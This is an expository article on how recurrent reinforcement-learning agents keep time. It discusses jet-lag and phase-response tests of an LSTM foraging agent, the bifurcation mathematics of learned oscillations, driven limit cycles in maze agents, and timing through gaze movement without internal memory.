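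*Evaluation of the Digital Ventilated Cage® system for circadian phenotyping* reports that twelve mice needed about six days to adjust to a six-hour shift, the same quarter of a cycle as the agent's. The agent took about half as many days, but its schedule moved later, while the mice's moved earlier. Labash and colleagues do not report testing the agent with a single early dawn, so it may adjust more slowly or more quickly in that direction.

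### What the early exit rules out

Suppose the agent normally leaves the food at step 15 of the light period. If steps are counted from the start of the test, day 2 begins at step 40. Without a shift, day 3 would begin at step 80 and the agent would leave at step 95. With the shift, day 3 begins at step 90, so the right time to leave is step 105.

An agent that counted 15 steps from the latest dawn would leave at step 105, on time. An agent whose rhythm had not yet adjusted would leave at step 95, ten steps too early. The early exit on day 3 is therefore evidence against a pure counter that restarts at each dawn.

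The agent left too early after both the long night and the long day. Counting 35 steps from the last dusk would explain only the first result. Dusk came at step 60 in the long-night version, so the count would end too early, but it came at step 70 in the long-day version, so the count would end on time at step 105.

A count of 55 steps from the previous day's dawn is harder to rule out, because it would end at step 95 in both versions. But by day 4, the previous dawn would already be on the new schedule, and the agent would be on time after a single bad day. The gradual correction over days 4 and 5 is therefore as informative as the early exit itself. (The published histograms pool 1,000 runs, so a gradual change could in principle come from runs that each switched abruptly but on different days. Plots of single runs would settle this.)

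The two versions differ only between steps 60 and 70, when the light is on in one and off in the other. The light is identical from step 70 onwards, but the agent's timing on day 3 still differed slightly between them. The hidden state must have carried some trace of the earlier difference through twenty dark steps and a new dawn. The lag may have been stronger after the long night because the agent had met only a dawn on the new schedule, whereas after the long day it had met both a dusk and a dawn.

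### Mixtures of counter and clock

The evidence is weaker against a counter that only partly resets at each dawn, keeping some of the error from the day before. An agent with such a counter would leave early on day 3 and improve over the following days, just as one with an entrained rhythm would. Only the persistence test distinguishes the two, because the counter would stop when no new dawn came.

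The network could also contain both a counter and a rhythm, and use both to decide when to leave. If the agent would leave at step 105 using only the counter and at step 95 using only the rhythm, it would leave at step 100 by weighting them equally. A rhythm that had already corrected half of its error would produce the same behaviour on its own. An experimenter could separate these cases by clamping the light after day 3. The rhythm would then continue on its new timing if it had shifted, or on its old timing if the counter had only hidden its error.

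There may be no sharp boundary between the two mechanisms. Pittayakanchit and colleagues describe a clock as a circular loop of radius R whose centre moves a distance L between day and night. When R is large compared with L, the clock's own rhythm dominates. When R is zero, only two resting points remain, one for day and one for night, and the state moves between them as the light changes, like an hourglass. They could move continuously from one extreme to the other by varying R/L.

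A system may also keep cycling by itself in constant light but not in constant darkness, or the reverse. *Evolution of self-sustained circadian rhythms is facilitated by seasonal change of daylight* reports a simulation of one million random networks of ten genes that inhibit one another. All of them cycled daily when light and dark alternated, but only 6.4% kept cycling in constant light or constant darkness.

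An agent whose hidden state oscillated in the light but settled to a fixed point in the dark would start every day from nearly the same state. It would show no jet lag after a long night, so it would look like a counter even though its state would keep oscillating in constant light. A similar ambiguity arises in *Drosophila ezoana uses an hour‐glass or highly damped circadian clock*, which describes a fruit fly that responds to a night length of about seven hours regardless of the length of the day or the whole cycle. An hourglass would explain this, but so would a weak oscillator that returns to the same phase at every nightfall.

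In the jet-lag test, a lag is evidence against a simple counter, but the absence of a lag would not be evidence against a rhythm, because some rhythms readjust very quickly. Granada and Herzel (2009), in *How to Achieve Fast Entrainment?*, cite experiments in which the central clock in the mammalian brain adjusted almost completely within a day of a six-hour shift.

A lag in readjusting does not prove that a rhythm sustains itself. *A damping circadian clock drives weak oscillations in metabolism and locomotor activity* describes an experiment in which aphids needed more than three to four days to adjust to a shifted light period. The experimenters concluded that an oscillator controlled the behaviour. Later evidence suggests that the aphids have an oscillator, but that it fades in constant conditions.

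### How a single flash shifts the rhythm

The jet-lag test shows that the rhythm readjusts, but not which part of the light signal corrects it. A phase response curve gives more detail by plotting how far a brief stimulus shifts a rhythm at each point in its cycle.

In people, light early in the night shifts the clock later, and light late in the night or early in the morning shifts it earlier. These shifts make sense as corrections, because light after the clock has reached night means the clock is ahead, while light before it has reached morning means it is behind. *Considerations and guidelines for photic measurement in field studies* describes a laboratory study with 6.5-hour pulses of bright light. The shifts were largest when the light came about three to four hours before or after the nightly low point of body temperature. Light close to the low point, or in the middle of the day,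 had little effect. Dimmer or intermittent light produces the same pattern with smaller shifts.

Labash and colleagues measured the corresponding curves for two networks trained independently from different random starting weights. As in the persistence test, they held the daylight signal constant after four normal days, but on day 5 they inverted it for one step, giving a step of light in permanent night or a step of darkness in permanent day. On day 6 they measured how far the rhythm had moved. They repeated this with the inversion at different times of day 5 and averaged the shifts of each of the 128 LSTM cells over 200 runs.

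In the first network, a step of light advanced the rhythm around dawn and a step of darkness delayed it, while around dusk the effects were reversed. Its response to light resembled the human curve. The second network responded most strongly when light was missing late in the night or early in the day, so it seems to correct its timing mainly in the morning. The two networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same task, but they learned different ways of correcting their timing.

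The first network's curve fits the jet-lag results. After a delay of ten steps, darkness continues into early morning by the network's rhythm, and light continues into its evening. Both delay this network's rhythm, bringing it closer to the new light cycle. In the second network, the correction would have to come mostly from the dark morning.

The curves also help test whether the agent combines a counter with a clock. If any change from dark to light restarted the counter, a single flash in permanent night would set the count to dawn whenever it came, and could shift the timing by up to half a cycle, or 20 steps. The measured shifts were no larger than about three steps. The shift was still present a day later without any further change in the light, so the stimulus must have moved the rhythm itself and not just a counter running alongside it. These results do not exclude a counter that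 needs several steps of light before it restarts.

### From one correction to the next

One can describe readjustment as a series of daily corrections. Let e(n) be the number of steps by which the agent's clock is ahead of the environment in cycle n. Let R(e) be the total shift that one full cycle of light and dark causes when the clock starts with an error e. Then

e(n+1) = e(n) + R(e(n))

Biologists use maps of this kind to predict whether a clock will entrain. If the clock is already right, the cycle should leave it alone, so R(0) = 0. Close to zero, R is roughly a straight line with some slope s, so R(e) ≈ s·e and

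e(n) = (1 + s)ⁿ e(0)

The error shrinks to zero if 1 + s lies between −1 and 1, that is, if the slope s of R lies between −2 and 0. The following values are illustrative and do not come from the foraging agent; all start from an error of ten steps.

| Slope of R | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | The error grows |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | The clock ignores the light |
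| −0.4 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | The error shrinks gradually |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One cycle corrects the whole error |
| −1.6 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 | The clock overcorrects but settles |
| −2.2 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | Each overcorrection is larger than the last |

If dawn completely restarts a counter, the counter behaves as in the row with slope −1. The foraging agent behaved more as in the row with slope −0.4, since its error was visible on day 3 and shrank over the next few days. Labash and colleagues did not fit such a map to their agent, so its slope may well differ.

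Both limits on the slope appear in *Modeling Light Adaptation in Circadian Clock* (Tsumoto, Kurosawa and colleagues, 2011), which models the clock of the fungus *Neurospora* mathematically. The model's clock has a period of 21.5 hours on its own, so light must delay it by 2.5 hours a day to keep it on a 24-hour schedule. When the response to light was weak, no timing of the light produced a delay that large, and the clock drifted. Above a threshold strength, it locked to the day. At nearly four times the threshold, the slope reached −2.02 and the clock overcorrected, repeating only every four days. When the response at that strength faded over the last three hours of the day instead of ending abruptly at dusk, the slope was −1.60 and the clock stayed locked. So a stronger response to the signal is not always better, although Tsumoto and colleagues knew of no experiment in which very bright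 light had made a real clock overcorrect.

An entrained clock can also keep a constant error. If the agent's own cycle lasted 41 steps, it would lose one step a day, and with a slope of −0.4 it would settle 2.5 steps behind, where the daily correction equals the loss. In people, del Olmo and colleagues report, a 12-minute difference in the clock's own period can shift daily activity by 90 minutes, which would correspond to a slope of about −0.13 in the simple map. The human clock also gradually adjusts its period to the 24-hour day, according to *Can Morning Light Phase Advance Human Melatonin Rhythms*, so it comes to need less correction. The map does not include this adjustment. A constant error need not hurt the foraging agent's performance, because training can link the departure to whichever phase of the internal rhythm comes at the right moment. It can hurt performance if the length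 of the cycle later changes permanently.

### Large errors and the limits of the map

The straight-line approximation fails for large errors. In a 40-step cycle, a clock that is 20 steps ahead is in the same position as one that is 20 steps behind, so R must have the same value at both errors. A straight line with a slope of −0.4 would require a delay of eight steps and an advance of eight steps at once. If R changes smoothly, it must cross zero a second time, with a rising slope. At that point the clock receives no net correction, but small deviations from that point grow.

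This second crossing determines which way a clock readjusts. *Entrainment dynamics of forced hierarchical circadian systems revealed by 2-dimensional maps* (2019) gives an example with a stable phase at 10.2 and an unstable one at 17.2. Clocks that started at 16.5 and at 18, on either side of the unstable phase, reached the stable one from opposite directions. Some clocks in the model delayed at first and then advanced to finish readjusting.

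Readjustment is slow near the unstable phase. Suppose R follows a sine wave, a shape that *Human Chronotypes from a Theoretical Perspective* uses for human clocks, with a slope of −0.4 at zero. An error of ten steps would then shrink by about 2.5 steps in the first cycle, but an error of 19 steps would shrink by only 0.4. Granada and Herzel's simulated clock took one day to entrain from one starting phase and eight days from another, under the same signal. The number of days an agent takes therefore depends partly on its starting phase. The foraging agent took only slightly longer to recover from a full reversal than from a ten-step shift, so it probably did not spend long near an unstable phase.

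The map also uses a single number, the error, to describe the state of the clock. This works when a disturbed clock returns to its usual loop well before the next correction. In one of Granada and Herzel's simulations, the clock returned too slowly, and repeated pulses enlarged the loop. The first pulse shifted the clock by up to four hours, but later ones shifted it by less than half an hour. The foraging agent's LSTM layer has 128 cells, so a shift in the environment could similarly disturb more than the phase of the agent's rhythm.

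The measured phase response curves also do not give R directly. Labash and colleagues used stimuli that lasted a single step, while a shifted day exposes the agent to many steps in a row with light or darkness at the wrong time, and the effects of these steps may not simply add up. Measuring the response to a lasting change from dark to light and from light to dark would be closer to the task. *The cyanobacterial circadian clock follows midday in vivo and in vitro* describes such measurements on purified clock proteins. A change from daytime to nighttime conditions in the clock's morning immediately delayed the clock by about three hours and also lengthened its period by about two hours. The experimenters had to follow the rhythm long enough to separate the two effects, and the same would be necessary with an agent.

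### Other optimisers, layers and sizes

Labash and colleagues repeated the jet-lag test on all nine variants of their set-up. Eight of these changed the optimisation algorithm (to RMSprop or plain stochastic gradient descent), the distribution of starting weights, the size of a layer or the type of recurrent network. In all eight, the rhythm adjusted to the shift within two to three days, and the agent again left the food area close to the end of the day.

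The exception was a network that they trained with a penalty on the weights of its LSTM layer. The penalty combined two common terms:

penalty = λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The first term, L1, sums the absolute values of the weights w, and the second, L2, sums their squares. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Both terms keep the weights small, and L1 in particular tends to zero out weights that contribute little. This network's rhythm did not adapt to the shift.

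The penalised network kept a rhythm in constant conditions but failed to readjust it when the environment shifted, which shows that a rhythm can persist without being entrainable.

Labash and colleagues do not explain the failure. The penalty may have weakened the connections that carry the daylight signal into the LSTM layer. Training on identical days would have done little to prevent this, since a network could score well by following a fixed timetable. If the connections were weakened, the penalised network should have a nearly flat phase response curve and unusually small weights from the daylight signal. The result may also depend on chance, since they appear to have tested one trained network per variant. Training a penalised network on days of irregular length would show whether entrainment returns when scoring well requires the signal.

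## How training produces an oscillation inside the network

The foraging agent's LSTM layer oscillates in constant light after training but not before. At some point during training, the weights must have moved from values that let the layer's activity become steady to values that sustain the oscillation.

### Fixed points and cycles

Under a constant input c, the update f(h, c) depends only on the hidden state, so it can be written as a map F from one state to the next:

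h(t+1) = F(h(t))

A fixed point is a state h\* for which F(h\*) = h\*, so a network that reaches it stays there. The lecture notes *Bifurcations and Chaos in Dynamical Systems* define an attractor as a bounded region that the state approaches arbitrarily closely from some set of starting points. A stable fixed point is the simplest attractor, and a limit cycle is another.

Whether a fixed point is stable depends on what happens to a tiny deviation d from it. For tiny deviations, F acts like a matrix J, the table of its partial derivatives at the fixed point:

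d(t+1) = J d(t)

The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks deviations in particular directions. An eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks a deviation by a tenth at every step. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which rotate the deviation. A pair of size 0.9 at an angle of 9 degrees turns the deviation by 9 degrees per step while shrinking it by a tenth, so the state spirals into the fixed point. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, meaning that all the eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane.

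An angle of 9 degrees (2π/40 in radians) is the relevant one for the forager, because 40 such steps make a full turn.

Training changes the weights and so moves the eigenvalues. Suppose one complex pair has size 1 + α, and training slowly raises α from negative to positive. The state then spirals away from the fixed point instead of towards it. If the network's nonlinearity limits the growth, the state ends up circling the fixed point at some distance. This change is a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* describes it as the discrete-time analogue of the Hopf bifurcation, through which a continuous-time system starts to oscillate.

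The simplest version uses two numbers, the distance ρ from the fixed point and the angle φ around it:

ρ → ρ(1 + α − bρ²)

φ → φ + θ

Here θ is the angle turned per step, and b is a positive constant that sets how strongly the nonlinearity limits growth. The distance stops changing when bρ² = α, so the cycle has radius √(α/b). This radius grows from zero as the square root of α, but the rotation is θ per step from the moment the cycle appears. The following values are illustrative, with b = 1 and θ = 9 degrees.

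| α | A tiny oscillation after 40 steps | Radius in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 45% of its size | 0 |
| −0.01 | 67% of its size | 0 |
| 0.01 | 149% of its size | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 480% of its size | 0.2 |

This is the supercritical, or soft, form of the bifurcation. If b were negative, nothing nearby would stop the outward spiral, and the network could start to oscillate only by jumping to an attractor farther out.

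In discrete time, the state may land on different points in each lap. If it turned by 9.1 degrees per step, 40 steps would take it 4 degrees past its starting point, and it would gradually fill in the whole curve. The limit cycle of a recurrent network is generally a closed curve of this kind, and its period need not be a whole number of steps.

The standard theorem also does not apply at angles of 180, 120 or 90 degrees, where the state would repeat every two, three or four steps. At these angles the closed curve may fail to appear, or several may appear at once. The forager's angle of 9 degrees is not affected, but the units of the video agent that marks every fourth frame cycled every four steps, which corresponds to 90 degrees. An explanation that works for the forager may therefore not apply to the video agent.

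### The onset in the foraging agent

After each training episode from the 33rd to the 132nd, Labash and colleagues tested the agent in permanent daylight and recorded the activation of one LSTM neuron. They plotted the activation against its value ten steps earlier. Ten steps is a quarter of a 40-step cycle, so an oscillation with that period appears as an open loop, while constant activity appears as a single point.

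The neuron stayed near zero until about episode 55, when a loop appeared. The loop grew until about episode 100 and then kept nearly the same size. Its period was roughly 40 steps throughout.

The power spectra, which measure how strong the activity is at each frequency, are consistent with this. In both permanent day and permanent night, a peak near one cycle per day became visible after 60 to 80 episodes. On a logarithmic scale, which makes weak peaks easier to see, the peak in permanent day appeared earlier. The spectra also contained peaks at multiples of the daily frequency, so the oscillation was not a pure sine wave. All 128 neurons had similar spectra.

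A supercritical Neimark-Sacker bifurcation would produce an oscillation whose amplitude grows from zero and whose frequency is nonzero from the start. The recordings look more like this than like another common route to oscillation, in which the cycle appears at full size and is extremely slow at first. However, Labash and colleagues only conjecture that the bifurcation is Neimark-Sacker, and they report no eigenvalues.

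The timing of the onset is also less certain than it appears from the plot. Just below the bifurcation, a disturbed network oscillates for a long time before it comes to rest. With α = −0.001, an oscillation would still have 96% of its amplitude after a full cycle, so in a single short test run it could be mistaken for a sustained one. Each training episode also includes 640 weight updates, four for each of its 160 steps, so tests made once per episode could miss a small jump in amplitude.

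One could test the conjecture directly by finding the fixed point after each episode, computing the eigenvalues of J, and checking whether a complex pair leaves the unit circle near 9 degrees. Every input would have to be held constant, not only the light, because otherwise the network would not follow a single map F. A cruder test could use the existing recordings. If α rose steadily from episode 55 to episode 100, then under the square root law the loop should have reached half its final size by about episode 66.

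A different network might start to oscillate in a different way. Labash and colleagues measured the phase response curves of two models and found that the two corrected their timing differently. They ask whether such cycles could come from different types of bifurcation.

### A rhythm that comes before the skill

The oscillation appears early in training. The first 32 episodes only fill the memory from which the network later learns, and no weights change during them. By episode 55 the network has therefore been learning for only 23 episodes. But those 23 episodes include about 15,000 weight updates, each using sixteen stored episodes, so the network has by then processed each stored episode more than 4,000 times on average.

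At episode 55, the exploration schedule makes 99.8% of the agent's training actions random, so the agent can hardly behave well whatever the network has learned. Even in tests, the average score of the seven models that Labash and colleagues tracked was still not positive after roughly 5,000 episodes. The rhythm is present after about 1% of that time, so well-timed behaviour cannot have produced it.

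A more likely cause is that a Q-network learns by predicting discounted future reward, which in this environment depends on the time of day. This is an inference, since Labash and colleagues do not discuss why the rhythm appears so long before the score improves.

Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.25 points per light step, or five points a day, and is always home at night. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is 13.8 at dawn, 12.6 at noon, 11.2 at dusk and 12.4 at midnight. The expected return is almost the same at noon and midnight, so the daylight signal alone is nearly useless for predicting it. A network that tracks the phase can predict the fall from dawn to dusk and the rise back to dawn. Tracking the phase reduces the network's prediction error long before it affects the score.

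The actual targets are messier. They depend on where the agent and the food are, and early in training they rest on the network's own crude estimates. But the pattern does not require skilful play. An agent that wanders at random loses points on nearly every dark step, so its prospects also worsen towards dusk and improve towards dawn, and much more steeply. (The network could capture only part of this, because as described it cannot output a negative value for the best action.)

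The argument explains why the network would develop a memory for the phase, but not why this memory should keep cycling in constant light, because a count of the steps since dawn or dusk would predict the value equally well.

One possibility is that training strengthens the network's response to the daily cycle and overshoots. If the network has a pair of eigenvalues of size m at 9 degrees, a weak input that repeats every 40 steps produces an oscillation whose amplitude is proportional to 1/(1 − m), which is 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. Training that amplifies the daily signal would therefore push the pair towards the unit circle, and a small further change could carry it across. Nobody seems to have checked this in the forager, but measuring the eigenvalues to test for the bifurcation would also test this idea.

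Two training runs, each of a few hundred episodes at most, could test whether the rhythm arises because the network learns to predict value. In the first, the discount factor would be zero, so the network would have to predict only the immediate reward. That reward depends almost entirely on the current light, the positions and the action, so the rhythm should appear much later or never. In the second, all actions would stay random. If learning to predict value produces the rhythm, the rhythm should still appear at around the usual episode.

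### Cycles that need an outside push

A network can oscillate every day without having gone through any bifurcation. Take a single number that moves a tenth of the way towards the daylight signal at each step:

h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 0.1 × light(t)

When 20 light steps alternate with 20 dark ones, h settles into a steady oscillation between 0.11 and 0.89, and it returns to this oscillation after any disturbance. It first exceeds 0.8 after fifteen steps of light, so an agent could use that level as a signal to go home. In permanent light, however, h gradually rises to 1 and stays there, which shows that the oscillation was driven by the alternating light.

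The update is contractive because the gap between two copies with different starting values shrinks by a tenth at every step. Once its input stops changing, it must therefore settle to a constant value.

Li and colleagues repeatedly restarted agents on the same maze or game level and found loops in them that may be of this kind. The maze agents moved through ten-by-ten grids with randomly placed obstacles and saw only the three-by-three block of cells around them. Other agents played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels.

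The networks included plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units and Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state through time. Li and colleagues trained some with a gradient-based method and others with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. In all of these settings, the hidden state settled into a closed loop once the agent had found a good route. After a full lap, the hidden state typically returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point.

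To measure stability, they ran pairs of almost identical simulations and tracked the distance δ between them. The average rate at which this distance grows is a Lyapunov exponent, approximately

(1/K) log [δ(K) / δ(0)]

where K is the number of steps, here 1,000. A negative exponent means that the two runs come together, and a positive one that they drift apart. The exponents of the trained networks were concentrated below zero, while those of random, untrained networks were positive.

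Li and colleagues take the negative values as the signature of a limit cycle, which is not quite right for a cycle that a network sustains by itself. Under constant input, such a cycle has one neutral direction, along its phase, so its largest exponent is zero. In the two-number map above, each step multiplies an error in the radius by about 1 − 2α, but an error in the angle does not shrink, just as two good clocks set an hour apart stay an hour apart.

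A periodic input removes this neutrality by pulling both copies towards the same phase. In the illustrative map, where daily corrections have a slope of −0.4, a timing difference shrinks to 60% of its size over each 40-step day, giving an exponent of about −0.013 per step. An entrained clock and a contracting network therefore both have negative exponents under ordinary conditions, and only a constant input can distinguish them.

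| | Largest exponent under periodic input | Largest exponent under constant input |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting network | Negative | Negative, and the state comes to rest |
| Self-sustained clock, entrained by the input | Negative | Zero, and the state keeps cycling |

The perturbation tests have the same limitation, because the network kept receiving observations. In most mazes and games the hidden state soon returned to its loop after a burst of random noise, but in two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, it often stayed off the loop for much longer. Both games have many moving enemies or fish that the agent does not control, so the observations repeat less exactly from one attempt to the next. That fits the idea that repetition in the input maintains the loop.

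Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the restarts, which they compare to kicks at regular intervals, but they deny that the loops are a trivial effect. To show this, they replayed the observations recorded from one lap to a network started from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of the resulting loops were stable, but most would have produced the wrong actions. An agent on one of these "ghost orbits" would leave its route and stop receiving the recorded observations. Only a few tight clusters of loops produced the actions that keep those observations coming.

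This shows that training shaped the loops, and that the agent and its maze sustain the cycle together. Li and colleagues use the term limit cycle for this joint system, whose dynamics include the restarts, and the term is reasonable in that sense. But they do not report holding the observations constant to test whether the network could keep the cycle going without the maze.

One of their analyses comes close to testing whether the network can oscillate on its own, because it leaves out the external input. They treated the network's update as a continuous flow, with h changing at the rate f(h) − h, and computed eigenvalues at 50 points along one agent's loop. All had negative real parts, which they interpreted as contraction. But the real network updates in discrete steps. In such a network, a pair of eigenvalues of size 1.01 at ±9 degrees makes an oscillation grow by about half in every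 40-step cycle. Their real part is 0.998, and subtracting 1 for the continuous version gives −0.002. The analysis would classify this growing oscillation as stable, so it cannot rule out that the network generates a slow rhythm itself.

The loops are probably driven by the restarts, which explain them well, but the evidence is not conclusive. Clamping a trained maze agent's observations would be an easy way to test this.

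A driven cycle can still hold much of what an agent has learned. Li and colleagues used 20,000 samples per setting to compare the distances between agents' routes with the distances between the matching loops in the hidden state. The correlation was 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes and 0.75 for agents with gated recurrent units in the game *Jumper*. Similar routes had neighbouring loops, and transplanting the relevant part of the hidden state let an agent skip most of its exploration. These agents had stored something about their current maze, but their oscillating hidden state doesn't prove that they had internalised a rhythm.

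### When a cycle outlasts its drive

A driven cycle can turn into a self-sustained one if the activity it produces changes the network's connections. In July 2026, Fournier, Spallanzani and Urbani (2026), in *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity*, analysed a mathematical model in which this happens under some conditions and fails under others. The model has no reward and no prediction error. Its connections follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between two units when they are active together:

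p dA/dt = −A + (k/N) xᵢxⱼ

Here A is the strength of the plastic link between units i and j, xᵢ and xⱼ are their activities, and N is the number of units. k sets the strength of the plasticity, and p sets its timescale. The units also have fixed random interactions, which by themselves make the activity chaotic.

During stimulation, every unit receives an input that oscillates at the same frequency but with its own random phase. Fournier and colleagues then remove the input, freeze the connections, and observe what the network does. This is much like holding the light constant for a trained forager with frozen weights.

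The network keeps cycling only when the input and the plasticity have both been strong enough. Otherwise, it returns to chaos or settles at a fixed point. In an intermediate region, the activity is chaotic but retains a trace of the input's frequency. For a fixed, sufficiently strong input, raising k moves the network first into this intermediate region and then into the region of limit cycles.

Simulations of a more standard random neural network gave similar results. Without plasticity, large networks of this type either settle to a fixed point or become chaotic, and do not spontaneously form stable cycles.

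It is unclear how much this explains about the forager, because the forager's weights change by a very different rule, one that reduces prediction errors. Still, the model shows that exposure to a periodic input can be enough to produce a self-sustained cycle, even when keeping time brings no benefit. This makes it less surprising that the forager has a rhythm at episode 55, thousands of episodes before it scores well.

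The period of the model's learned cycle also differs slightly from that of the input. The clamped forager's period was "roughly" 40 steps, and such a small mismatch would go unnoticed over four days, especially since the light normally corrects it.

If the plasticity continues after the input stops, the oscillation persists for a while and then dies away. Fournier and colleagues found that the network kept its cycle for good if they froze the connections before the oscillation died away, but lost it if they froze them later. In the case of loss they examined, the network ended up at a fixed point. An agent that kept learning during a clamping test could similarly unlearn the rhythm the test was meant to detect, which is another reason to freeze the weights first.

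Averaging across networks can also hide such cycles. Fournier and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 1,024 units each. Every network settled into a limit cycle, but the periods differed slightly, so the networks drifted out of step and the oscillation faded from the average. A study of how often trained foragers develop a rhythm should therefore examine each network separately, since a flat average could come from networks that are all oscillating.

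## Agents that keep time without an internal rhythm

The forager keeps time with an oscillation in its LSTM layer, but an agent can also keep time without one. Ben Deverett and colleagues at DeepMind trained two agents to reproduce a time interval, one with an LSTM layer and one with no memory. According to *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, both learned the task, the LSTM agent by counting and the memoryless agent by moving its gaze along a fixed path.

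### Reproducing an interval

The agent faces a simulated screen and moves its gaze in small steps. It first looks at a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere. A red flash then marks the start of an interval and a yellow flash marks its end. The agent then has to wait for the same length of time before it looks at the target.

The interval varies randomly from trial to trial, between 10 and 100 frames in steps of ten (roughly 0.17 to 1.7 seconds at 60 frames per second). The agent can't predict the interval, so a rhythm with one fixed period would not produce the right wait by itself.

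A trial earned a reward if the error was within a tolerance. For each interval, the tolerance began at 20 frames, fell to 12 after two rewards, and then tightened further. The wide initial tolerance made the first rewards easy to find. After a 10-frame interval, for example, an agent could at first earn a reward by looking at the target immediately.

Both agents processed the image with the same network, followed by a layer of 128 units. This layer was an LSTM in one agent and feedforward in the other. A feedforward layer computes its output from the current frame alone, so the second agent had a reactive policy.

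### Counting up and back down

The recurrent agent reproduced the intervals almost perfectly. Deverett and colleagues found that the strongest pattern of activity shared by its LSTM cells rose steadily from the red flash to the yellow one, then fell, returning to its starting value after the same interval had passed again.

If the activity rises by k per frame, it reaches kT after T frames. If it then falls at the same rate, it takes another T frames to return to its starting level. The same rule works for every interval, which fits the finding that the agent also reproduced untrained intervals well, both between and beyond the trained ones.

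This is a cue-started counter, because the red flash starts the count and the yellow flash reverses it. However, Deverett and colleagues only recorded the activity and did not alter the count to see whether the response changed with it. The agent's gaze stayed near the cross during the interval, but during the reproduction it moved steadily towards the target and arrived at the right moment. Its position therefore indicated how much time was left, so the falling activity could partly reflect what the agent was seeing.

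In another variant, the LSTM layer had fixed random weights, and only the layers around it could learn. This agent learned the task as well as the original. A random recurrent network still responds to a flash with activity that changes from frame to frame, and the output layer can learn which pattern goes with which elapsed time. The connections that carry the memory therefore do not need to be trained. Deverett and colleagues do not report how this agent kept time, so it may also have relied on its gaze.

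### Storing time in the gaze

The feedforward agent learned more slowly and was less accurate. Its waits varied more, and they were too long for the shortest intervals and too short for the longest. It also did worse on untrained intervals. But it clearly timed its responses, although it had no hidden state in which to keep a count.

The agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the red flash, its gaze moved along nearly the same path in every trial. When the yellow flash came, the gaze left this path and followed another one to the target. The longer the interval between the flashes, the further the gaze had moved along the first path, and the longer it then took to reach the target.

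A fourth neighbour in the village, Vera, could keep time this way. She sets out at the morning bell on a circular walk that takes twelve hours. At every fork, she looks at where she is and takes the turning she always takes there. She feeds the cat on time when she gets home, without keeping track of how long she has been walking.

If p is the gaze position, and a is the movement the agent chooses when it sees the screen from there, then

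p(t+1) = p(t) + a(p(t), flash(t))

This has the same form as a recurrent network's update, with the position in place of the hidden state. But the position is part of the environment, and the agent has to read it from every frame.

The gaze's position has to store whether the yellow flash has happened as well as how much time has passed, because the flash is brief and nothing else on the screen shows afterwards that it happened. The agent can behave differently before and after the flash only if its gaze is in a different place afterwards. Once the gaze leaves the first path, the rest of its journey must also last as long as the journey to that point.

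A path of this kind is noisier than a good counter. If each step varied independently, the spread of the waits would grow with the square root of the interval, an exponent of 0.5. In people and animals, the spread often grows in proportion to the interval, an exponent of 1. Deverett and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.7 for the agent. A statistical model of human timing also fitted the agent's waits fairly well, including their lean towards the average, so an agent can make human-like timing errors without an internal clock.

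The feedforward agent also depended more on how training assigned credit for rewards. Shortening the segments used by the reinforcement learning algorithm from 100 steps to ten severely impaired the feedforward agent but not the recurrent one. A reward at the end of a long wait depends on movements made many frames earlier, and the feedforward agent had no hidden state through which training could link the two.

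### A reactive policy in a world that remembers

The feedforward agent shows that an agent can put information about when an event is due into the environment and read it back. Its policy can then be reactive at every step while the agent and environment together keep time. An agent can therefore act before an event without carrying this information internally, contrary to the argument from anticipation.

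*Learning Policies with External Memory* studies this idea under the name stigmergy, a term from research on how animals coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. In one version, the agent's observation includes memory bits, and with enough of them, the best memoryless policy makes the whole agent behave optimally. Deverett and colleagues call their agent's strategy "autostigmergy" because the agent leaves the trace for itself. Their agent had no memory bits and learned to use its gaze position instead.

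Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalise the idea mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that another particular observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that she had the page open before. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing information about what comes next. A point on the gaze path is close to an artifact, because an agent that reaches it has almost certainly passed the earlier points.

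In experiments by Martin and colleagues, agents searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a view of the shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. This result alone is weak evidence of memory, because a path drawn in advance also shows the agent where to go. The researchers also report that some agents needed less capacity when the path formed during the interaction, which is closer to the gaze agent's situation.

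A forager could use the same method. The five-by-five grid has a closed route of exactly 20 steps that starts at home, passes through all nine food cells and visits no cell twice. An agent with no memory could leave when the light comes on, choose each move from its current cell alone, and be home at nightfall, so it would lose nothing by being out in the dark. Each new food item would lie ahead on the route with a probability of 4/9, so the agent would collect just under two items a day. That is less than the five or so that an agent with a sense of time can expect, but more than it would get by staying at home. This result comes from a calculation, not a trained agent, but it shows that coming home before dark does not prove that an agent has an internal memory of the hour.

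Agents without an internal rhythm keep time less well when the environment offers few ways to record elapsed time. In one task of the kitchen benchmark, the oven runs for either a short or a long time, and the agent must then deliver the soup to the counter that matches. Pednekar and colleagues found that an agent without a recurrent layer always learned to deliver soup, but learned to choose the counter by cooking time in only 8.3% of runs. Among LSTM agents with 125 or 256 units that delivered soup, 98% to 100% learned to choose the counter by cooking time. The kitchen has at most fifteen cells, and returning to the oven for the soup probably removes most of the information about elapsed time that the agent's position held.

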